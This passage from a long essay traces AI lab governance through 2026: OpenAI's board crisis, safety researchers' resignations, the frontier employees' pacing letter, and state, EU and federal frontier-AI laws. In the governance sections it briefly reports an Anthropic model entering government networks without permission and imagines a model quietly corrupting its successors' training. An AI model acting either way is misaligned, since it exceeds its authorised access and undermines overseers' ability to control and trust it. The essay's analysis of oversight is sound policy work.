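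The year's events barely contradict the weak form of the claim, that costly reforms erode more often than cheap ones. This list of decisions was compiled after their outcomes were known. It also probably flatters the labs, because companies announce their pauses but not their decisions against pausing. The warnings at OpenAI became public only because someone showed the emails to a newspaper. OpenAI put its schedule first before the attack on Hugging Face and became more cautious afterwards, when carrying on as before had also become costly. A company under commercial pressure would behave this way whatever its leaders believe.

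Two days after the second essay, Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. If he is right, the strong form is false and the weak form may well be true.

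## What departures and protests by insiders show

Besides revealing ignored warnings, insiders can describe how a lab's leaders reason and whether anyone can overrule them. OpenAI's board tried to overrule Sam Altman in November 2023 by dismissing him.

### The board that fired its chief executive

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it restructured in 2019 to raise capital, the nonprofit's board kept control, and its independent directors held no shares. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

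OpenAI (2023) announced on 17 November that its board had removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman (The Star, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Another director, Helen Toner, had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She told an interviewer that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board (Fortune, 2024).

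Altman returned five days later. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had offered to create an AI project for Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and any staff who left with them, as California Insider reported. Fortune (2023) reported that hundreds of employees had signed a letter asking the board to resign within three days of the dismissal. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Sutskever. He testified that he did it to save the company, according to Fortune (2026). Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, signed because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety, according to Sarkariforms' account of her testimony.

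The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but they lost because the staff could leave and a much richer company was ready to hire them. Many employees also held stakes in OpenAI that would have become worthless if it collapsed.

It is less clear that commercial pressure overturned a decision made for safety. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that Altman's dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or the pace of development. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, which began after the company had rehired Altman. But the company had already told employees that the dismissal was not about safety on the weekend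 of the crisis, before the outcome was known.

That finding is narrower than it sounds, because a board also can't supervise safety if it can't trust its chief executive's reports. McCauley testified that directors doubted they had meaningful oversight when the stakes for safety were about to rise. The crisis is good evidence that formal control can fail the first time someone uses it. It is weaker evidence for the absorption prediction, because that prediction concerns safety measures that cost money, and because a board that had prepared its staff and explained its reasons might have won.

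Scholars have drawn opposite lessons from OpenAI's crisis. A writer for Lawfare argued that people charged with protecting the public interest need more insulation from the profit motive. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, warns that such guardians may also do too much, since they don't answer to investors and can harm the mission they are supposed to protect. In its view, this explains why Anthropic's designers let a large enough majority of investors dismiss the company's guardians. That makes a repeat of OpenAI's crisis less likely, but it also leaves the guardians unable to resist united investors.

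### What the restructuring left in place

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. The nonprofit would have lost control of the business and focused on charity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for changes, and OpenAI completed a different version in October 2025 after making 20 concessions to them. The table is based on a comparison in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics. AGI in the table means artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people.

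| | 2019–2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit controls the business | Yes, including its management | No | It appoints the directors and can veto safety decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI, and help it | Yes | Not by default | Yes, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |
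| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company grows enough |

The most useful concession concerns the nonprofit's safety committee, which can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), OpenAI's chair, Taylor, called the result the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

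The critics considered it much better than the original proposal but worse than the arrangement it replaced. With one exception, the same people sat on both boards, so directors would have to enforce the mission against a business they also ran. Shareholders with a two-thirds majority can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any year. The nonprofit gets extra shares only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to prefer speed.

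OpenAI weakened a safeguard that made it harder to raise money, as the weak form of the absorption prediction implies. It kept part of the safeguard because officials with legal power over charities insisted. Elon Musk's lawsuit produced no ruling on whether the company had betrayed its founding purpose, because the jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)).

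### The people who left OpenAI in 2024

Sutskever and Jan Leike led the Superalignment team, the main group doing the research to which OpenAI had pledged computing power. Both resigned in May 2024, and the company closed the team. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time and that his team had struggled to get computing power, a claim that later reporting supported. He then joined Anthropic to continue the same research.

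Sutskever, by contrast, wrote in his public farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman's leadership. Two years later, under oath, he described the evidence he had collected against Altman. He may have been sincere both times, since he could have distrusted Altman and still expected the company to succeed. But anyone who relied on the farewell alone would have badly underestimated his concerns.

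Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had left a month before them. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. At the time, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After reporters revealed the practice, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and released former employees from the agreements. His willingness to lose so much is strong evidence that he meant what he said. The agreements also make the silence of people who left earlier hard to interpret.

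In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, also left. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, that the world wasn't ready either, and that he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree. He said he was leaving to publish more freely and be more independent, which were milder reasons than Leike's. OpenAI broke up his AGI Readiness team, where Campbell also worked. She testified that about half of its members left the company instead of taking other jobs there. She thought OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward products and would struggle to achieve its mission without the team's work. But she also thought Musk's xAI probably had a worse approach to safety.

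These accounts support one another on OpenAI's priorities, and two of them concern teams that the company closed. They don't show that it stopped those teams' work, because a company can close a team and move its members to others, an option OpenAI offered Campbell's colleagues. Without figures for how many people did safety research before and after the closures, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI cut that research or reorganised it.

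### Anthropic's turn

Until 2026, most public resignations of this kind were aimed at OpenAI (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). In February, Mrinank Sharma, who had led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left with a letter warning that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one (Gizmodo). He wrote that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, including at Anthropic, but he gave no example, so the letter is too vague to support a claim about anything Anthropic did. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week. She wrote in the New York Times that she objected to advertising in ChatGPT because people confide in it and advertisers' money would tempt the company to exploit that. Her complaint is about commercial pressure rather than catastrophe.

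Jacob Coxon was much more specific about the danger when he resigned on 8 September. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, he thought many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should take. He was optimistic that labs and governments could still coordinate, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

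Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, giving up shares he would have received two months later, though he still had shares in OpenAI. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. He is therefore a good witness to how his colleagues justified the race, but he didn't report misconduct. The OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring in 2026 described something the company had failed to do, so their emails are better evidence of how a lab behaves.

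Some of the best support for Coxon came from people who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. He believed the company was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise win. He added that the plan, to the extent there was one, was to make AIs good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's models. Marks stayed because he hoped his research would make extinction less likely. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but *I Agree With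 Jacob* (paddo, 2026) points out that Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

So Coxon and his former employer disagree mostly about what to do, not about the risk. Hubinger's percentage is a personal guess, and other researchers would put it near zero. But when he says there is no plan, he is describing his own field, where he is well placed to know.

Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's in 2024. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts at least four similar warnings from more senior people since 2023, so new information can't explain the difference. The attention was still politically useful. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the warning when he promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Huamani, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). Within days, the heads of several labs had also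 endorsed slowing down (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026), though the attack on Hugging Face had already put them under pressure.

### The statement of July 2026

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of the frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. They added that society might need the option to buy time, but that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

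The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures the day after publication. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Amodei, Leike and Jared Kaplan from Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* counted five of Anthropic's seven co-founders and one of DeepMind's three among them. xAI was conspicuously absent. Anthropic supported the letter outright. OpenAI said that the world might need to pace AI at some point, and that it hoped to contribute to US government-led work on the tools to do so.

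An early count by Andrew Trask, which Mowshowitz quotes, compared the names with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough because LinkedIn's totals include sales staff, lawyers and others whom the organisers may never have approached. If a quarter of Anthropic's employees were researchers (an invented figure) and only researchers signed, the share among them would be 39%. Signing was also easier at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed, than at a company whose leaders stayed silent, so the differences between companies may reflect how free employees felt to sign as well as what they believed.

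Nate Soares, who wants a treaty to stop the work, went through the statement clause by clause. He welcomed it as progress and praised the passage on automated research, but thought the statement as a whole played down the danger. He took its opening line, that a better future "is not guaranteed", to mean that experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and said that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge would close it at once. He thought "emerging risks" would make readers think of models breaking into other companies, when many signatories meant AI displacing humanity. He argued that security measures and oversight would be useless once recursive self-improvement began in earnest. He would have asked for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control."

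Mowshowitz agreed that this wording was better, but thought the organisers would have got far fewer signatures if they had used the word "stop". He defended the ambiguity as deliberate, and argued that security measures were necessary even if they weren't sufficient.

Because the letter is ambiguous, though, outsiders can't tell from the number of signatures how many people want a slowdown. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague who signed as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Marks later described the letter's intent as slowing down to build AI more safely, which goes beyond what its text requests. It is still safe to conclude that many senior people at rival labs fear automated research and want a way to slow it, which outsiders could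 not have established from resignations alone.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who leave can speak more freely, but they are also the most likely to be unhappy. Someone who moves quietly to another job, satisfied or not, rarely makes the news. Critics who left after losing an argument may overestimate a lab's failings, and those who hold shares in a rival may gain from damage to the lab. Kokotajlo and Coxon are more credible than most in this respect because they risked a real loss by speaking out or leaving.

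People who stay have more recent knowledge and sometimes influence. But their pay depends on the company, and they may have become used to risks that would have alarmed them when they joined. New employees can also be constrained. Carlsmith wrote frankly about people who fear AI and work at labs, and noted that he had shared his post with Anthropic's communications staff before publishing.

Departures can also change how much a lab's staff appear to trust its leaders, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, of whom 40 distrust its leaders, and that 30% of the distrustful and 5% of the others leave each year (all invented figures). After two years, about 20 distrustful researchers and 54 others remain, so the share who distrust the leaders has fallen from 40% to 27%. New recruits would probably lower it further, since people who distrust a lab are less likely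 to apply.

To correct for this, an outsider would need to know how many people worked on safety each year, how many left, and why. Labs rarely publish any of this information. Campbell's estimate that half of her team left is unusual because it gives departures as a share of the team.

### Why both camps claim this evidence

Abolitionists can point out that OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove its chief executive but could not keep him out for a week, and that the people who best understood the company's safety work kept leaving. Anthropic hired some of them. Senior researchers there think the company may help to kill everyone, but they keep working because others would build the technology anyway. If that reasoning prevents the most worried people in the industry from stopping, adding more worried people is unlikely to help.

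A reformist can answer that worried people inside the labs made the July statement possible. If they had all refused to work there, the chief scientists of competing companies would have had fewer colleagues urging them to sign, and outsiders would know much less about the danger. Leike also continued his research elsewhere after leaving OpenAI. After the statement appeared, Kokotajlo, by then an outside forecaster, became substantially more optimistic that people would choose wisely.

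Testimony can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on what the labs would have done without these employees. But staff can have power when they act together. In 2023, OpenAI's employees forced the company to restore its chief executive within five days. The people who left over safety in the following three years mostly went alone or in small groups, and none of them stopped a lab. Mowshowitz urged employees to organise soon, because he expects them to lose their leverage over time. A threat to walk out gives a safety campaign much less leverage once AI can do the work of the people who leave.

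## Whether engagement led to binding law

METR hoped in 2023 that companies would try out safety policies voluntarily and that regulators would then make the best parts compulsory. This has partly happened. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws under which developers of the most capable models are expected to have a safety framework. But no American AI safety law yet lets a government block a dangerous release, and the first serious attempt at a tough law failed.

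### The defeat of SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener outlined a California safety bill in September 2023, within days of Anthropic's first RSP. By 2024 the outline had become SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of either harm. The fine for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or about $10 million for the cheapest model covered.

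OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that frontier safety should be left to the federal government and that the bill might drive talent out of California. Sam Altman had told the US Senate in May 2023 that a federal agency should license the most capable models, so the company could claim to be consistent. But no such federal law was close to passing.

In July 2024, Anthropic objected that California's SB 1047 would let the state punish developers before any harm had occurred. Lawmakers then limited most of that power to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat, and dropped a planned regulator. Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, supported the bill, and more than 100 current and former employees of the leading labs asked Newsom to sign it.

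Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than whether people used them in risky settings. Investors, academics and members of Congress had also opposed it, so the labs were not solely to blame. Still, safety advocates had joined these companies partly to make regulation easier to pass, and three of the five frontier labs fought the first bill that would have placed a significant burden on them. Anthropic gave lukewarm support only after lawmakers had weakened the bill.

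### How the frameworks became law

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which required much less of developers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and it takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act already imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, and in July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that companies can sign to show how they will meet those duties. Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026.

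The table shows what became of the main elements of the labs' voluntary policies.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations, from companies with revenue over $500 million | Much the same | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Follow it and send it to the EU's AI Office |
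| Waiting if a model is too dangerous | Not required | Not required | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable by the company's own stated criteria |
| Report on each new model | Public, no later than release | Public, no later than release | To the AI Office, no later than release |
| Testing by outsiders | Disclose how far the company uses it | Disclose how far the company uses it | Required, with exceptions |
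| Reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more |

Most of what SB 53 requires was already normal practice at the leading labs. Anthropic endorsed the bill on the ground that it would formalise what the company and several of its rivals were doing. But Google's three-week delay in publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI's longer delay for Grok 4, would probably now be illegal in California. SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

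Neither American law made the promise to wait binding. New York's legislature had passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Hochul negotiated both provisions away after heavy industry lobbying. The EU code kept a condition for proceeding, but each company writes its own criteria. Anthropic signed the code in July 2025 and withdrew its pledge to pause seven months later, so its commitment under the code may now be firmer than the one it made on its own.

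SB 53 also shares a weakness with the RSP, because a company can loosen its own commitments. The law requires a company to follow its published framework, but the company can weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy, so California had no obvious ground for objecting when Anthropic changed the RSP in February 2026.

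Vague wording makes even the current version of a framework hard to enforce. That same month, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI had worded the requirement ambiguously, so both readings were arguable.

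For a hypothetical lab with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's largest fine for a single violation would be $1 million, while the EU's would be $600 million. The EU can also restrict a model or order it off the market. But the EU's code of practice is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, although both must still comply with the AI Act in some other way.

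Thresholds based on computing power leave out efficient models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion word fragments. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter for each fragment, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. Few people thought V3 could cause a catastrophe, but a later model trained with as little computing power might.

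### Attempts to bar state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to prevent states from regulating AI for ten years, without creating any federal rules to replace theirs. Amodei publicly opposed the provision, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn and failed. In December, Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

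Later proposals offered more in return for limiting state laws. In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it combined a three-year limit on state laws with rules on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By December, none of the three main frontier bills in Congress would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this change remarkable.

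The industry had spent heavily to get the opposite result. Leading the Future, a political group that wants one national policy instead of many state laws, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

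In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That was about a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised, but politicians who wanted to regulate AI could now also expect some help from the industry. Anthropic may have had business reasons, since rules modelled on its own practices would burden its competitors more. People who wanted such rules for safety reasons would still have welcomed the money.

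### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

At the end of September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI met Trump and signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give the responsible staff enough authority to prevent unauthorised hacking, bring in outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcing it.

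The Joint Commitment had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the companies then agreed with the White House's Super Intelligence Force:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

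The deadlines make this pact easier to check than the 2023 White House commitments. But the pact sets no date for finishing an audit, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and receive the first report years later. The pact probably changes little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had outside evaluators in their offices, but it could change more at xAI and Meta.

Duball calls the pact a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposed. The danger is that politicians may treat it as a reason not to legislate. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said only strong liability, regulation and a change in the competition between labs would reduce the risks.

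The federal government may since have gone a little beyond voluntary promises. AiSeek, a news summary site, reported in *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) that the administration began requiring AI companies to report security incidents in October. The site linked the change to Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models had entered government networks without permission. It was unclear what penalties applied, if any, so it's hard to tell how much this differs from a rule that is only morally binding.

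### What Congress has considered

Obernolte and Trahan's draft became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with two other Republicans and two other Democrats, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, had worried about the June draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Purser credited outside feedback for the new bill's stronger audits and narrower limits on state law. Miles Brundage founded AVERI after leaving OpenAI, so in this case experience inside a lab influenced a federal bill fairly directly.

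The July bill would have carried the labs' voluntary practices much further than SB 53 did. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each model and report critical incidents |
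| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in 36 months | Publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed verification organisation with access to unredacted records at any time |

The verification organisation would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh the remaining risk. METR does roughly this work at Anthropic, but a developer under this system could not withhold evidence from its examiners or dismiss them without hiring others. However, a secretive lab that spent billions and sold nothing would fall outside the two higher tiers and so avoid audits entirely.

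If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could restrict its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, after which the Secretary would need fresh findings to renew it. A company that defied an order could be fined $10 million a day for each violation. That is about 18% of the average daily revenue of the hypothetical lab with $20 billion in annual revenue, so a company might conceivably pay the fine and carry on. But wilful violations would also be crimes, and the risk of prison would probably deter executives.

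Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). The revised bill dropped the limits on stronger state laws and kept the government's power to block dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, it still relied on independent verification organisations and set no binding federal safety standards. The bill became more acceptable to safety advocates at about the time it lost its main Republican sponsor, Obernolte, who had not formally joined the revised version.

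Two stronger proposals followed within a fortnight. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would put into law what the Trump administration was already doing in practice. The draft SAFE AI Act, from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let the federal testing centre limit how fast capabilities grow or how far AI takes over research. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately.

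### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's principles

In June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should regulate frontier AI much as they regulate aircraft. He wrote that Anthropic had supported transparency laws first because nobody in 2023 or 2024 knew what form the risks would take, and premature rules might have missed the worst ones. He now wanted compulsory testing by qualified third parties for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed "unacceptable risks" in these areas. He thought stricter rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft.

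Anthropic turned these ideas into a draft bill and showed it privately to lawmakers. Politico obtained a copy and published it on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The table compares the draft with the July version of the FRONTIER Act, based on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

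| | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | At least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Must the risk be imminent? | Yes | Yes |
| What the government can restrict | Development, release and internal use | Release and use |
| Who can halt a model | The Commerce Secretary, subject to review by the courts | A judge in Washington, DC |
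| Outside examiners | Licensed by Commerce, with continuous access at the largest labs | Registered with Commerce, with periodic evaluations |
| Deadline for examiners to report an imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| State laws | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk | Overrides some state laws |

Anthropic didn't invent the number of deaths in its draft, which attracted most of the headlines. SB 53 uses almost the same figures to define the catastrophic risks that companies must assess, and the FRONTIER Act uses them for emergency orders. The more important differences are that Anthropic's draft would require a judge's order to halt a model and would not clearly cover the development stage.

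Both bills require that a risk be imminent, which is a weakness. A model that quietly corrupted the training of its successors might do no damage for years, and it would be hard to show that a disaster was close. In 2024, Anthropic had objected to state action before harm occurred, and SB 1047's final text included a similar imminence requirement.

Many safety advocates criticised Anthropic’s draft AI bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Shakeel Hashim called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than under existing law. He thought Anthropic’s business interests had outweighed its concern for safety, and feared that a weak law would prevent a stronger one. Gold reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026) that the company was on the defensive by 20 October.

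Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine. A spokesperson said it represented proposals the company had openly advocated since June and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (Bot Mutiny). That is only partly convincing, because automated research was one of the four dangers Amodei named in June, but in October it was missing from the reported grounds for blocking a model. An "imminent" risk is also a much narrower ground than an "unacceptable" one.

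Anthropic had a good reason to want a judge involved. Amodei had asked in June for protection against political favouritism, and the government had designated his company a supply-chain risk earlier that year. An official who can halt any model can also use that power to punish a company that annoys the president. But the July FRONTIER Act dealt with this too, through hearings, time limits and appeals, without making the government go to court first.

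Six weeks after the leak, Amodei named five elements he thought any effective federal law should contain. Mowshowitz lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei also wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed "in most areas", and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm caused by their carelessness.

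These principles go well beyond the October draft. It had periodic evaluators instead of embedded ones, and its reported terms included no speed limit. Amodei may have changed his mind, responded to the criticism, or saved his more ambitious ideas for an essay while his lobbyists promoted a bill they thought could pass. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing a new draft that includes all five principles. Mowshowitz agreed with him about state laws and liability, and would allow at most a very narrow limit on what states can do.

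### Who shaped the law

The history of these laws somewhat supports the claim that labs shape regulation to suit themselves. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, California dropped the annual audits, the shutdown requirement, the duty of care and the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. It kept the framework and the reports, which the leading labs were mostly producing already. New York similarly dropped the ban on dangerous releases from its law. These changes are consistent with the weak form of the absorption prediction, although governors made the final decisions and had their own reasons to avoid a fight with a large local industry.

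Engagement with the labs much more plausibly determined what the laws contain than whether they exist. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before any lab published a safety framework, and Wiener's first outline appeared before anyone could have learned much from the RSP. The opposing claim, that no such law would exist if the labs hadn't first shown that its requirements were workable, is therefore too strong. But legislators could write "publish a framework and follow it" into SB 53 because a dozen companies had such documents. They could propose verification organisations in 2026 because METR and others had tried the work and found out what access it needs.

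Voluntary practice can also hinder legislation, as Christiano worried in 2023. While SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Trump could cite the Joint Commitment while he opposed legislation. Neither was a very effective substitute for law, since California passed SB 53 anyway and the strongest federal bills appeared about two months after the Joint Commitment.

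Alarming events seem to have done more than years of practice to make those bills possible. Amodei's main example of why governments should act now was Claude Mythos Preview, not anything companies had disclosed under the transparency laws. But those events don't fully explain the bills. Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so they must have drafted most of it before the public knew of the attack. When politicians suddenly wanted a law, they had a detailed text to strengthen, and people from the reformist side had helped improve it.

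The current Congress ends in early January. Any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, and the SAFE AI Act is still only a discussion draft, so the sponsors of all three proposals will probably have to introduce them in the next Congress. A lab gives up less by supporting a strict law than by slowing down alone, because the law would bind its rivals too. An endorsement from Anthropic or OpenAI would therefore be poor evidence that either is willing to make a sacrifice, but it could still help the law pass.

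## Whether engagement sped up the race

People who worried about AI helped create the companies that the new AI laws restrain. Abolitionists regard this as the worst part of the record. Failing to make the labs safer would only have wasted reformists' time, but if they also brought dangerous AI closer, their work left the world worse off than if they had done nothing.

### Why the labs exist

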